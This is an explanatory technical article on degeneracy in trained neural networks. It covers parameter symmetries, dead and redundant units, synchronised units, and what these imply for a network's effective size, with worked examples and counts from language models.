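# Degeneracy in trained neural networks and their effective size

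## Parameters, functions and directions that change nothing

A neural network is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are set during training so that the function fits a body of data. Large networks have many billions of parameters, but this count is often a poor measure of how much a network has learned, because many parameters in a trained network can be changed or removed with little effect on the outputs. Researchers call this property degeneracy, and it affects how complicated a trained network really is. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) argues that degeneracy also makes it harder to work out a network's algorithm from its weights, because parameters that take no part in the computation obscure the ones that do.

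### What a network computes

Neural networks are built from units, also called neurons. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, sums the products, adds a bias, and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units that share the same inputs form a layer, and their outputs, multiplied by outgoing weights, feed into the next layer. The layers between the input and the final output are called hidden layers.

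Münchmeyer and Shiu (2024), in *Shallow Neural Network*, a university lecture, start from about the smallest network that does anything interesting, with one input x, one hidden layer of three ReLU units, and one output:

f(x) = a₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + a₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + a₃·ReLU(w₃x + b₃) + c

The network has ten parameters: three incoming weights w, three biases b, three outgoing weights a, and an offset c that raises or lowers the whole graph. The graph is a line with a kink for each unit, located where that unit's sum w·x + b crosses zero, so three units give at most three kinks and four straight pieces.

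Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. For a network that predicts numbers, the usual loss is the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the correct answers. Training starts from random parameters and moves them, in many small steps, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

### One function, many parameter settings

A network's full list of parameters, θ, determines the function it computes. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in their survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, call this assignment of functions to parameter settings the realization map. In many architectures several settings, often infinitely many, produce the same function, so the function alone is not enough to identify which setting produced it.

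Here is a case small enough to check by hand. Give the ten-parameter network the values

f(x) = 1·ReLU(x−1) + 0.5·ReLU(2x−2) + 4·ReLU(x−10) + 0

and suppose that all its inputs lie between 0 and 3.

| Unit | Incoming weight | Bias | Outgoing weight | Kink at | What it adds for x in [0,3] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | x = 1 | ReLU(x−1) |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | 0.5 | x = 1 | ReLU(x−1) |
| 3 | 1 | −10 | 4 | x = 10 | 0 |

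Unit 2 contributes the same function as unit 1, because 2x−2 is twice x−1 and the outgoing weight of 0.5 cancels the factor of two. Unit 3 outputs zero unless the input exceeds 10. So on these inputs the whole network computes 2·ReLU(x−1), which is zero up to x = 1 and then rises with slope 2. The network has ten parameters, but three numbers are enough to describe this function, namely the position of the kink, the slope after it, and the height of the flat part.

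Several of the ten parameters can therefore change without affecting the function. For example, the outgoing weight of unit 1 can rise by some amount if that of unit 2 falls by half as much. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (Theiss, Saxe and colleagues, 2026) proves a general rule that covers this trade. For ReLU units that share a kink and switch on in the same direction, the rule requires only that one total stay fixed. With one input, that total is the sum of incoming weight times outgoing weight. Here it is 1·1 + 2·0.5 = 2, and every way of splitting the 2 between the units gives the same function. All three parameters of unit 3 can also change, within limits.

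A free direction is a way of moving the parameters that leaves the outputs on the data unchanged. Degeneracy means that other settings near a given one compute the same or nearly the same function. Changing only the bias of unit 1, however, splits the shared kink into two, and the resulting function needs more than three numbers to describe it. The three features therefore describe the current function but not every function near it, which is one reason why counting "the parameters that matter" is harder than it sounds.

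### Exact or approximate, everywhere or only on the data

Raising the bias of unit 3 from −10 moves its kink left, from x = 10 towards the data. The outputs on [0,3] stay exactly the same until the bias reaches −3. At −2.9, the unit is active for inputs between 2.9 and 3 and adds up to 0.4 to the output. This change is small, but it makes the degeneracy approximate.

To say how small, one needs a yardstick. Bushnaq and colleagues propose the behavioural loss, which compares a changed network with the original one, θ\*, on the same n inputs, and ignores the correct answers altogether:

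L_B(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ( f_θ(x) − f_θ\*(x) )²

With inputs spread evenly over [0,3], the shifted bias gives a behavioural loss of about 0.0018. Two settings count as "the same function" if the loss is below a chosen tolerance, ε, so these two are equivalent at ε = 0.01 but not at ε = 0.001. Bushnaq and colleagues regard the choice of ε as an open problem. They suggest fitting it to the question, for instance by using the spread between networks trained on the same task from different random parameters. The choice is hard to avoid because they expect dependences between units in real networks to be only approximate.

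Two networks can have the same training loss and compute different functions, so the ordinary training loss would be a poor substitute here. Theiss and colleagues give an example with XOR, the task of answering 1 when exactly one of two binary inputs is 1. Gradient descent from random starting points found six distinct two-unit ReLU networks that solve it, and they fall into two families that compute different functions of the plane.

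The equality may hold for all inputs or only some. Units 1 and 2 of the example agree for every x, but unit 3 is irrelevant only while x is at most 10. At x = 11 the full network outputs 24, while 2·ReLU(x−1) gives 20. Zhao and colleagues therefore distinguish transformations that preserve the function on all inputs from data-dependent ones, which preserve it on a given batch but not necessarily on other inputs. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) adopts a formal definition in which the permitted transformation may vary with the batch. In the example, if the data go up to 3, the bias of unit 3 can rise from −10 to −3 without changing the outputs on those data, but adding a data point at 9.5 lowers that limit to −9.5.

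Anyone who deletes unit 3 is therefore assuming that future inputs will resemble the data. Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights during training, makes the deletion somewhat safer. As Bushnaq and colleagues point out, it pushes weights that have no effect on the training outputs towards zero. With enough weight decay, the outgoing weight of 4 would shrink, and so would the discrepancy at x = 11.

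### Degeneracy that comes with the architecture

Some free directions exist in every network with a given architecture, whatever it has learned, while others depend on the particular parameter values that training has reached. The architectural kind is well understood, and three cases cover most examples.

**Permutation.** Swapping two units of a hidden layer, together with their incoming weights, biases and outgoing weights, does not change the sum they contribute to. A layer of d₁ units has d₁! orderings (1·2·3·…·d₁), so the example has six. This holds for any activation function that all the units share. Permutation produces separate copies of a solution, but no direction along which the parameters could move continuously from one copy to the next.

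**Rescaling.** For any positive k, ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by k and dividing its outgoing weights by k leaves the output unchanged. In the example, unit 2 is unit 1 rescaled with k = 2. Because k varies continuously, each hidden ReLU unit adds one free direction, for a total of d₁ in the layer (*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, 2026). Rescaling doesn't work for the smooth S-shaped functions sigmoid and tanh. For a tanh unit, the only similar change that preserves the output is flipping the signs of its incoming and outgoing weights together.

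**The attention product.** Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, represent each word or word fragment (a token) by a vector and move information between tokens with components called attention heads. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, write the work of one head in three steps. A matrix W_V turns the vector x_j of each token into a shorter "value" vector, W_V x_j. The head then mixes these values across tokens, with proportions A_ij that say how much token i draws on token j. Finally a matrix W_O maps the mixture back to full length. Put together, token i receives

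Σ_j A_ij · W_O W_V x_j

and the two matrices appear only as the product W_O W_V. For any invertible matrix g, one can replace W_V by g·W_V and W_O by W_O·g⁻¹, and g cancels. If the value vectors have length d_head, g has d_head² entries to choose, so each head carries that many free directions. The matrices that determine the proportions A_ij, W_Q and W_K, also matter only through a product, which gives the same number again.

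These numbers are small compared with the total parameter count. In a model whose token vectors have length 4,096, the four matrices of an attention head with value vectors of length 128 hold 2,097,152 numbers. The two symmetries account for 32,768 of them, about 1.6 per cent. The share is even smaller for ReLU layers. A unit with a thousand incoming weights, a thousand outgoing weights and a bias has 2,001 parameters, and rescaling makes one of them redundant.

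*Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters* (Grillo and Montúfar, 2026) calculates the functional dimension of ReLU architectures, which is the largest number of independent ways in which small parameter changes can alter a network's outputs, taken over all parameter settings and finite sets of inputs. If the input and hidden layers all have width at least two, this dimension equals the number of parameters minus the number of hidden units. Rescaling accounts for the whole difference, at one dimension per hidden unit, so nearly all ReLU architectures impose no further redundancy of this kind.

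That is an upper bound, and a given network may fall well below it. Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues (2022) had already shown in *Functional dimension of feedforward ReLU neural networks* that the dimension near a setting varies across parameter space. In *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023) estimated how often randomly initialised networks have symmetries beyond permutation and rescaling. In their experiments, the probability of having none fell towards zero as networks got deeper and rose towards one as they got wider. A deep network can therefore be more degenerate than its architecture requires even before training, so "acquired in training" is a slightly inaccurate label for degeneracy specific to a parameter setting. This degeneracy doesn't always come from spare units either, since Grillo and Montúfar construct whole regions of parameter space where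 no unit is removable but free directions remain beyond those due to rescaling.

Their theorem does not apply to the example, which has a single input, but the features can be counted directly. If the kinks were at three different places inside the data, the network would have seven features (three kink positions, three changes of slope and an offset) from ten parameters. At the setting above it has only three features, so seven parameters are surplus. Three of these are surplus because of the architecture, and the other four because of where the kinks happen to lie. In large networks the architecture's share of the surplus must be far smaller. If a trained model behaves like one a tenth of its size, symmetries that cover one or two percent of the parameters cannot be the reason.

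### Curvature, and what "size" can mean

In a network of realistic size nobody can find the free directions by inspecting a table. The standard substitute is to examine how the loss curves around the trained setting. The Hessian, H, is the square matrix of the loss's second derivatives, with one row and one column per parameter. Near a minimum θ\*, a small move v changes the loss by roughly

L(θ\* + v) − L(θ\*) ≈ ½ vᵀHv

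so the Hessian gives the curvature in every direction at once. Along a free direction the loss is constant and the curvature is zero. The converse can fail: the function w⁴ has zero second derivative at w = 0 and still rises whichever way one moves. The number of independent directions with nonzero curvature is the rank of the Hessian, which for the behavioural loss of the example is three. At a degenerate minimum the second-order picture is no longer enough to tell how quickly the region of low loss shrinks as the tolerance tightens, and Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, use a different quantity there, the learning coefficient, which measures that rate directly.

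The size of a network can therefore be measured in at least three ways. The parameter count, which is ten in the example, determines how much memory the network occupies. A second measure is the number of directions in which a change would alter the outputs. A third is the length in bits of the shortest message from which somebody else could reconstruct the function. The second and third measures can differ greatly. A network with a million weights copied from the successive digits of π may depend on every one of them, yet a few lines of code specify it completely. A single weight that has to be right to thirty decimal places is only one direction, but specifying it takes about a hundred bits.

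## Dead units

Researchers call a unit dead if it outputs zero on every input in the data considered. The third unit of the example network is dead because it outputs zero for every input between 0 and 3. Dead units are the easiest form of degeneracy to understand and, in ReLU networks, the easiest to count.

### Why a silent ReLU unit stops learning

Training changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient, the derivative of the loss with respect to that parameter. Take one data point x with correct answer y, and the squared error L = (f(x) − y)². For a unit with incoming weight w, bias b and outgoing weight a, write z = wx + b for the number that enters the ReLU. The chain rule gives

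∂L/∂a = 2(f(x) − y) · ReLU(z)

∂L/∂w = 2(f(x) − y) · a · ReLU′(z) · x

∂L/∂b = 2(f(x) − y) · a · ReLU′(z)

where ReLU′ is the slope of the ReLU, 1 for positive z and 0 for negative z. For unit 3, z = x − 10, which lies between −10 and −7 on the data. All three gradients therefore contain a factor of zero, and they vanish however wrong the network's answer is.

*Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in a network of any shape, if the slope of a unit's activation function is zero on every input it receives, the gradients of its incoming parameters vanish on every batch, so gradient descent never changes them. The theorem also covers a tanh unit whose incoming weights are so large that its output is stuck near +1 or −1. That unit is frozen but not dead, because its output isn't zero and its outgoing weights can still change.

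A unit is dead only with respect to the inputs it encounters. In a deep network, a later layer's inputs change as earlier layers train, and this change can make a dead unit active again. Weight decay also changes a dead unit's weights, because it shrinks them even when their gradient is zero. But if it shrinks w and b by the same factor, wx + b keeps its sign and the unit stays dead.

A single large update can kill a healthy unit. Suppose the example network trains on one more data point, x = 3, with correct answer 2. The network outputs 4 there, so the factor 2(f(x) − y) is 4. Unit 1 has w = 1, b = −1 and a = 1, so its gradients are 12 for w and 4 for b. With a step size of 0.01, the unit moves to w = 0.88 and b = −1.04, and still fires for x above about 1.18. With a step size of 0.1, it moves to w = −0.2 and b = −1.4. Then wx + b is negative everywhere between 0 and 3, so no later step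 on these data can revive the unit.

Units can also be dead almost from the start of training. In *The Empirical Size of Trained Neural Networks*, Chen, Gamst and Walker (2016) trained ReLU networks with three inputs and twenty hidden layers of 64 units for only five steps on random noise. On average over ten runs, 5 per cent of the units in the third layer, 20 per cent in the tenth and 30 per cent in the twentieth were zero on all the data. A network learns almost nothing from five steps on noise, so these units were dead because of the random starting weights and the depth of the network.

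### What a dead unit frees

All three parameters of unit 3 are free to vary. The outgoing weight can take any value, and the incoming weight and bias can take any values that keep the unit's output at zero. For inputs from 0 to 3, this means b ≤ 0 and 3w + b ≤ 0.

Most units in a transformer are in the feed-forward layers, which alternate with the attention heads. If the token vectors have length 768, each unit has 768 incoming weights, one bias and 768 outgoing weights, so a dead unit frees 1,537 parameters. A feed-forward layer commonly has four times as many units as the token vectors have entries, here 3,072, so many units must be dead before the layer's effective size is noticeably smaller.

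### Lookalikes

A unit with zero outgoing weights also contributes nothing, but it is in a different position. Its incoming weights and bias are free (769 of the 1,537 parameters) while its outgoing weights are not, because any change to them shows up in the output at once. And since the unit fires, the gradient for a is generally not zero, so one training step can put the unit back to work. Shirodkar (2026), in *Measuring Dead Directions*, uses the term "node-death" for the case where incoming and outgoing weights have both collapsed to zero. Weight decay pushes dead units towards that state. (How flat the loss is there depends on the activation function, a matter for the learning coefficient.)

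An always-on unit is active on every input in the data. If the bias of unit 1 were +1 instead of −1, its kink would lie at x = −1, outside the data, and the unit would compute the straight line x + 1 on [0,3]. Unlike a dead unit, it would receive gradients, and deleting it would change the output. But it would use three parameters to supply a slope and a constant, and the network's offset c already supplies a constant. A layer of only always-on units is a linear map.

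Some units fire very rarely but can matter a great deal. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found 5,351 units in the largest model they studied that each detect a handful of tokens, usually variants of one word. One of them responds to tokens such as "weather" and "Weather", so it would look dead on a text that never mentions the weather.

Confusing dead units with activation sparsity, the share of units that output zero on a given input, is the mistake most likely to produce wildly wrong numbers. *BitSparse* (2026) measured an average sparsity of 92.73 per cent in Nemotron-H-8B, a language model whose feed-forward layers use the squared ReLU, ReLU(z)². About 7 units in 100 are therefore active on a typical token, but they can be different units each time. A unit that is dead on these data outputs zero on every token, so at most 92.73 per cent of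 the units can be dead, and possibly none are. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, reached over 99 per cent sparsity by adding a mild penalty on the size of the activations, with negligible effect on the models' performance.

Sparsity and the share of dead units can still rise together. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) counts a unit as dead if it fires on fewer than one in a million validation inputs. In the model used in its experiments, 3.5 per cent of units are dead. Doubling the width of the feed-forward layers at the same sparsity setting raised the share to 22.9 per cent, and loosening that setting at the doubled width lowered it to 15.7 per cent.

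### Dead on which data?

At x = 11, unit 3 of the original example fires and raises the output from 20 to 24. If the network now trains on that point and the correct answer is 20, the unit has a gradient again. The factor 2(f(x) − y) is 8, and the gradients are 8 · 4 · 11 = 352 for w and 8 · 4 = 32 for b. Even with the small step size of 0.01, the update changes w to −2.52 and b to −10.32. The unit previously fired for every x above 10, but now it doesn't fire for any positive x.

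A unit is dead only with respect to a particular set of data. Voita and colleagues note that a unit that never fired in their sample of over 20 million tokens may be unable to fire, or may respond to something too rare to appear in the sample. A unit that fires on average once in ten million tokens would stay silent through 20 million with a probability of about e⁻², or 14 per cent, if firings were independent (in real text they aren't quite). Over a trillion tokens, the same unit would fire about 100,000 times.

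Some dead units can be identified without any data. If no input vector can be longer than R, then w·x + b is at most ‖w‖R + b, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. A ReLU unit for which this bound is negative can never fire. Many transformers normalise the vectors that enter a feed-forward layer, so such an R often exists. A unit that does not meet this condition may still never fire in practice.

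### Smooth and gated activations

The definition needs exact zeros, and most current language models hardly produce any. Two common replacements for the ReLU are

GELU(z) = z · Φ(z) and SiLU(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Both approach zero for very negative z without reaching it. At z = −3, GELU gives about −0.004 and SiLU about −0.14. The slope is generally not zero either, so a unit far down the negative side still receives a gradient, if a tiny one.

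In the SwiGLU layer, which *Prox* (2026) describes as the most widely adopted gated design in modern language models, each unit takes two weighted sums of its input, applies SiLU to one of them (the gate) and multiplies the results. The product is exactly zero only if one of the two sums is. With token vectors of length 768 and no biases, removing such a unit removes 3 · 768 = 2,304 parameters. *Stochastic activations* (2025) reports that in a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 94.8 per cent of the values after the gate's activation function were exactly zero with ReLU, and practically none with SiLU. With ReLU, many of the sums were exactly zero even before they entered the function, as one would expect if weight decay had shrunk their incoming weights to nothing. The paper calls these unused units dead neurons.

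Some recent models still produce exact zeros. *Training nGPT* (2026) uses the squared ReLU because the Nemotron-3 architecture does, but finds that SwiGLU reaches a training loss about 1 per cent lower and recommends switching to it.

For smooth activations, researchers replace "zero" with "small", but they disagree on what counts as small. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) treats a gated unit as active when the gate's output is above zero. Singh and Sajjad (2025), in *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, count a unit as dead if its activation function's output stays between −0.1 and 0.1 on all the data. A fixed band is stricter for some functions than for others. A GELU unit's output stays within the band once z is below about −1.5, but a SiLU unit's does so only once z is below about −3.5. In a gated unit, the band also applies to only one of the two factors, so a gate output of 0.1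 counts as small even if the other factor is 50 and the product is 5.

Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, use relative thresholds for both output and learning. They count a unit as dead if its average activation is below 5 per cent of the layer's median and, for both sets of incoming weights, its row in the training update is below 1 per cent of the average strength. They chose cut-offs that picked out the dead units in their own training runs.

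### Counts in language models

The best-known count of dead units is still by Voita and colleagues, who studied OPT, a family of ReLU language models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70 per cent of the units never fired. The dead units were all in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them. Voita and colleagues suggest that early layers handle a limited number of shallow patterns, such as individual words, so a wide layer has more units than it needs.

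| Count | Model and activation | Test for "dead" | Dead units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voita and colleagues | OPT-66B, ReLU | zero on over 20 million tokens | over 70% in some early layers |
| Singh and Sajjad | OPT-6.7B, ReLU | zero on five datasets | 23.35% of first layer, 0.14% of last |
| Singh and Sajjad | Phi-2, GELU | within ±0.1 on the same datasets | 21.51% of first layer, 0.01% of last |
| Singh and Sajjad | Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, SiLU gate | within ±0.1 on the same datasets | 0.05% and 0.02% of first layer |
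| Dewulf and colleagues | Rnj-1, GELU gate | relative output and update | 5,633 of 524,288 (1.1%) |
| Dewulf and colleagues | Laguna-XS.2, first layer | relative output and update | 2,341 of 8,192 (28.6%) |

Singh and Sajjad tested only the first, middle and last blocks of each model. They suspect that SiLU explains the low counts in Llama and Mistral. They may be right, but it is also harder for a SiLU unit to fall within the band they used, so the gap between 21.51 and 0.05 per cent reflects a stricter test as well as a difference between models.

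Dewulf and colleagues made the most recent counts and proposed a cause. Rnj-1 (8.3 billion parameters) and Laguna-XS.2 (33.4 billion) were both trained with Muon, an increasingly popular rule for turning gradients into updates. Muon collects the recent gradients of a layer's incoming weights in a matrix with one row per unit, and rescales the matrix so that it is equally strong in every independent direction. When the layer has more units than inputs, the rows can still differ greatly in size. A unit with small gradients then gets a small update, keeps contributing little, and gets small gradients again.

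To test Rnj-1 for dead units, Dewulf and colleagues froze its weights and accumulated gradients over a thousand steps on each of four datasets, which covered web text, code and mathematics. About 99.8 per cent of the units that were dead on one dataset were dead on all four. These units are therefore unlikely to respond only to a kind of text that one dataset lacked, though they may respond to inputs too rare to appear in any of the four. Past the tenth layer, fewer than 0.1 per cent of units were dead. Dewulf and colleagues call this part of their work preliminary, partly because testing a finished model cannot show how a unit changed during training.

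In nearly all of these counts, dead units cluster in early layers. They make up only a small share of the recent models. Around 1 per cent of the feed-forward units in Rnj-1 are dead, and the 28.6 per cent in Laguna-XS.2 covers only the model's one ordinary feed-forward layer. If a modern language model behaves like a much smaller one, dead units cannot account for most of the difference.

### When dead units are damage

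After training, a dead unit does no harm on familiar data, and deleting it saves memory. During training, however, it can no longer learn. Joudaki and colleagues say a network has lost plasticity when it can no longer learn new information as well as a freshly initialised network of the same design. Loss of plasticity differs from forgetting because the network may still do well on its old tasks.

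Researchers have documented the problem mostly in continual learning, where a network trains on a sequence of tasks, and in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the results of its own actions and its data change along with its behaviour. The usual symptoms include a growing number of dead units, very large weights and a loss of variety in what the units represent. Researchers also call units dormant when their output is not exactly zero but is negligible next to that of the rest of the layer. Units that die on early data could hinder later learning because they are still frozen when the task changes, so the network has to learn the new task with the remaining units.

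Language models can lose plasticity as well. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained transformers of 5 to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, and repeated the cycle up to 48 times. After each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly it learned. All the models eventually learned Vietnamese more slowly. The two smallest began to decline after the first cycle, and the model with 83 million parameters began to decline only after the seventh, or about 280 billion tokens. Models trained on a steady mixture of languages also declined, so plasticity loss does not require abrupt changes of task.

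How much of this is due to dead units is much less clear. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues tracked dormant units, growing weights and attention heads that had stopped doing useful work, and found no conclusive evidence that any of them was the cause. Joudaki and colleagues treat dead units as one of several traps, another being units that duplicate each other. They argue that the pressures that help a network generalise on a fixed task, such as the pressure to compress its representations into fewer dimensions, also push it towards these traps. On this view, a small effective size can help a network on its current task but hinder it on the next.

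The training runs by Dewulf and colleagues offer a more direct test of whether dead units harm performance, because two modified versions of Muon prevented them. At 1.1 billion parameters, the version called Aurora averaged 57.2 per cent on eight benchmarks, against 56.0 for ordinary Muon. The simpler version, U-NorMuon, also eliminated the dead units but averaged only 55.5. Aurora also changes the updates of living units, so its advantage may have little to do with the dead ones.

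## Redundant units, attention heads and layers

Deleting a dead unit requires no change elsewhere because the unit contributes nothing. A redundant unit makes a contribution that the other units already supply, or could supply after a change to their weights. In the example network, units 1 and 2 each contribute ReLU(x−1), so one unit with twice the outgoing weight could replace both.

### Duplicate units

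Deleting unit 2 alone halves the slope after the kink, and the output at x = 3 falls from 4 to 2. Raising the outgoing weight of unit 1 from 1 to 2 restores the original function. Two ReLU units can always be merged this way if their incoming weights and biases agree up to a positive factor, because only the sum of their contributions reaches the rest of the network. If the outgoing weights were 100 and −49, the contributions would still add up to 100 − 2·49 = 2, but deleting unit 2 alone would raise the output at x = 3 from 4 to 200. So deleting a redundant unit can change the function unless another unit's weights are adjusted too.

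The pair has six parameters, but its contribution depends on only two numbers, the position of the kink and the slope after it. Of the four surplus directions, two are the rescalings and one is the trade between the outgoing weights. The fourth moves the kinks apart. If the bias of unit 1 rises by δ and that of unit 2 falls by 2δ, the kinks move to 1 − δ and 1 + δ, and the two changes cancel for inputs above both kinks. The output changes only between the kinks, by at most δ. With inputs spread evenly over [0,3], the behavioural loss is 2δ³/9, or about 0.0002 for δ = 0.1. Changing only the bias of unit 1 by 0.1 gives a loss of about 0.0068, thirty times as much. Because the loss along the fourth direction grows with the cube of δ, its second derivative at δ = 0 is zero, so the Hessian has no curvature in that direction even though the function changes.

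### When a smaller network can compute the same function

For networks with one hidden layer of tanh units, mathematicians have a complete answer. Such a network computes

f(x) = c + Σᵢ aᵢ · tanh(wᵢx + bᵢ)

and Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, builds on a theorem that Sussmann proved in 1992. A network with fewer units can compute the same function for every x if, and only if, at least one of these conditions holds:

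- some unit has an outgoing weight of zero;
- some unit has an incoming weight of zero, so it outputs a constant;
- two units have the same incoming weight and the same bias;
- two units have opposite incoming weights and opposite biases, so their outputs are equal apart from the sign.

Settings that meet any of these conditions are called reducible, because a unit can be removed without changing the function. A constant unit can be removed by adding its contribution to the offset c. A duplicate can be removed by adding its outgoing weight to that of the matching unit, or subtracting it if the two units are opposites. Repeating these steps until no condition holds leaves the smallest network that computes the function. If a setting meets none of the conditions, the only equivalent settings come from reordering the units and flipping their signs. A network of three units then has 3!·2³ = 48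 equivalent settings, which are isolated from one another, so there is no free direction.

Each condition is an equation between real numbers, and parameters drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy such an equation with probability zero. Almost all tanh networks are therefore irreducible. *Learning on a Razor's Edge* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and Kohn, 2026) proves something similar for deep networks whose activation function is a generic polynomial of high degree. Almost every function such a network can compute comes from finitely many parameter settings. Networks in which some units have no outgoing weights are an exception.

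As Farrugia-Roberts points out, training doesn't draw parameters at random, so it may favour settings that chance would never produce. But gradient descent moves in finite steps, and it would normally approach such settings without reaching them exactly. For trained networks, it is therefore more useful to ask how nearly the conditions hold. Two tanh units with the same bias and incoming weights of 1 and 1.001 are not duplicates, but merging them changes almost nothing on inputs of ordinary size.

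(Dead ReLU units don't need a coincidence. A ReLU unit is dead when certain inequalities hold, and inequalities describe whole regions of parameter space.)

Swapping two units normally means jumping from one isolated equivalent setting to another, but one spare unit whose weights are all zero lets the network make the swap gradually. The spare first takes on the incoming weight and bias of unit A, which doesn't change the function because the spare's outgoing weight is zero. Then the outgoing weight moves from A to the spare, with the sum of the two held constant, and A becomes the new spare. Three such transfers exchange any two units without changing the function along the way. Farrugia-Roberts proves that paths like this connect all equivalent settings of a reducible network, and that a path between any two needs at most seven straight segments if half the units would be enough to compute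 the function.

### Units that switch on together

A single ReLU unit can sometimes replace two others without changing the network's outputs on the data, even if the two are not duplicates. Suppose the data are the four inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3, and two units compute ReLU(x − 1.2) and ReLU(x − 1.8). Both output 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and their sum is 1 at x = 2 and 3 at x = 3. The single unit 2·ReLU(x − 1.5) gives the same outputs as this sum at all four points. The two functions differ only between x = 1.2 and x = 1.8, where there are no data. At x = 1.5, for example, the pair outputs 0.3 and the single unit outputs 0.

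Bushnaq and colleagues call units synchronised if they fire on exactly the same inputs in the data. On those inputs the ReLU leaves every sum as it is, so a block of s synchronised units acts as one linear map. Write W_in for the matrix of the block's incoming weights, with one row per unit and the bias as the weight of an extra input fixed at 1, and W_out for the matrix of outgoing weights. Whenever the block is active, it contributes

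W_out · W_in · x

to the next layer, and otherwise it contributes nothing. As with the two matrices of an attention head, one can replace W_in by C·W_in and W_out by W_out·C⁻¹ for an invertible matrix C, and C cancels. The one restriction is that the units must keep firing on the same inputs. This is certain if C has no negative entries, and small negative entries do no harm either if none of the units' sums is exactly zero on the data.

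C has s rows and s columns, so it offers s² choices. If the rows of W_in are linearly independent, different choices of C produce different weights, and the block has s² free directions. A whole layer then has

N = Σ_a s_a²

free directions of this kind, where s_a is the number of units in block a. A unit that shares its firing pattern with no other forms a block of one and adds 1 to the sum, which is the ordinary rescaling. In the example with four data points, the block has two units, and the formula gives four free directions. Direct counting agrees, since the pair has six parameters and the data depend on only two numbers, the slope and the intercept of the line above the gap.

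If the rows are not independent, Bushnaq and colleagues replace s_a with the number of independent directions among the units' sums over the data. The duplicates in the ten-parameter network have proportional rows, so they count as 1² instead of 2². The rest of their surplus is counted under linear dependence among activations.

In a transformer with token vectors of length 768, a block of s synchronised units has 1,537·s parameters and s² free directions, so the free share is s/1,537. This is about 0.65 per cent for ten units, and it becomes large only if hundreds of units fire together. In the extreme case, a whole layer is synchronised and the two weight matrices around it act as a single matrix. If all the layers have the same width and the first matrix has full rank, the surplus equals the number of parameters in one of the two matrices.

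Exact synchronisation on that scale is implausible. Four points on a line allow only eight firing patterns, so at least two of any nine units must be synchronised, but with hundreds of inputs and millions of tokens, vastly more patterns are possible. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore extend the argument to units whose activations differ meaningfully on only a few data points. Changing the weights through C then raises the loss in proportion to the size of that difference.

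Attention heads can synchronise as well, with the attention proportions A_ij in place of the firing pattern. If two heads in the same layer always have the same proportions, together they contribute

Σ_j A_ij · (W_O¹W_V¹ + W_O²W_V²) x_j

to token i. Stacking the two value matrices on top of each other, and placing the two output matrices side by side, turns the sum in brackets into a single product with an inner dimension of 2·d_head. An invertible matrix of that size has 4·d_head² entries. The two heads would have 2·d_head² free directions anyway, so synchronisation adds another 2·d_head², provided that the stacked value matrix has full rank. For value vectors of length 128, this makes 32,768 extra free directions.

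Some evidence suggests a looser version of this across layers. *Cross-layer Attention Sharing for Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2024) reports that most transformer layers have highly similar attention patterns. But reusing one layer's attention weights in another was ineffective without rearranging the heads. Shallow layers, unlike deep ones, were also sensitive to small deviations in these weights.

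Synchronised units are free to vary, but it isn't always possible to remove even one of them. If ten synchronised units have independent incoming weights and independent outgoing weights, their linear map has rank ten, and nine units with the same firing pattern could not compute it. The pair in the four-point example can be replaced by one unit only because the network has a single output.

### Wider networks and frivolous units

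If a task needs only a limited number of units, a wider network should have more to spare. Casper, Boix and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Frivolous Units* by training image classifiers at widths from a quarter to four times the standard one. They looked for prunable units, which can be deleted without much change to the output, and redundant units. A unit is redundant, in the paper's stricter sense, if its activity is a linear combination of the activities of other units in its layer.

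They show by construction that neither prunability nor redundancy implies the other. The construction starts with a narrow network whose last hidden layer has activities u and outgoing weights θ, and doubles that layer. If the new units compute something unrelated to u and have outgoing weights of zero, they are prunable but not redundant. If instead the new units copy u, and the two halves of the layer have outgoing weights ½(θ + b) and ½(θ − b) for some large b, the outputs are still correct. Half the units are redundant, but deleting any one unit makes the output badly wrong, as in the split of 100 and −49.

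Casper and colleagues measured prunability by deleting units at random and recording how many they could remove before more than 20 per cent of the predicted labels changed. They measured average robustness this way because finding the largest removable set would have been computationally infeasible. To measure redundancy, they counted the independent directions needed to explain 95 per cent of the variance in a layer's activity, and treated any units beyond that number as redundant.

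On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, each doubling of the width multiplied the number of prunable units by 3.15 to 3.86 and redundant units by 1.79 to 2.20. A factor above 2 means that the number of these units grows faster than the width. Both factors were above 2 in nearly all the other experiments, which used smaller image datasets and artificial data. Dropout and weight decay had only a modest effect, but the variance of the random starting weights changed the relative numbers of prunable and redundant units.

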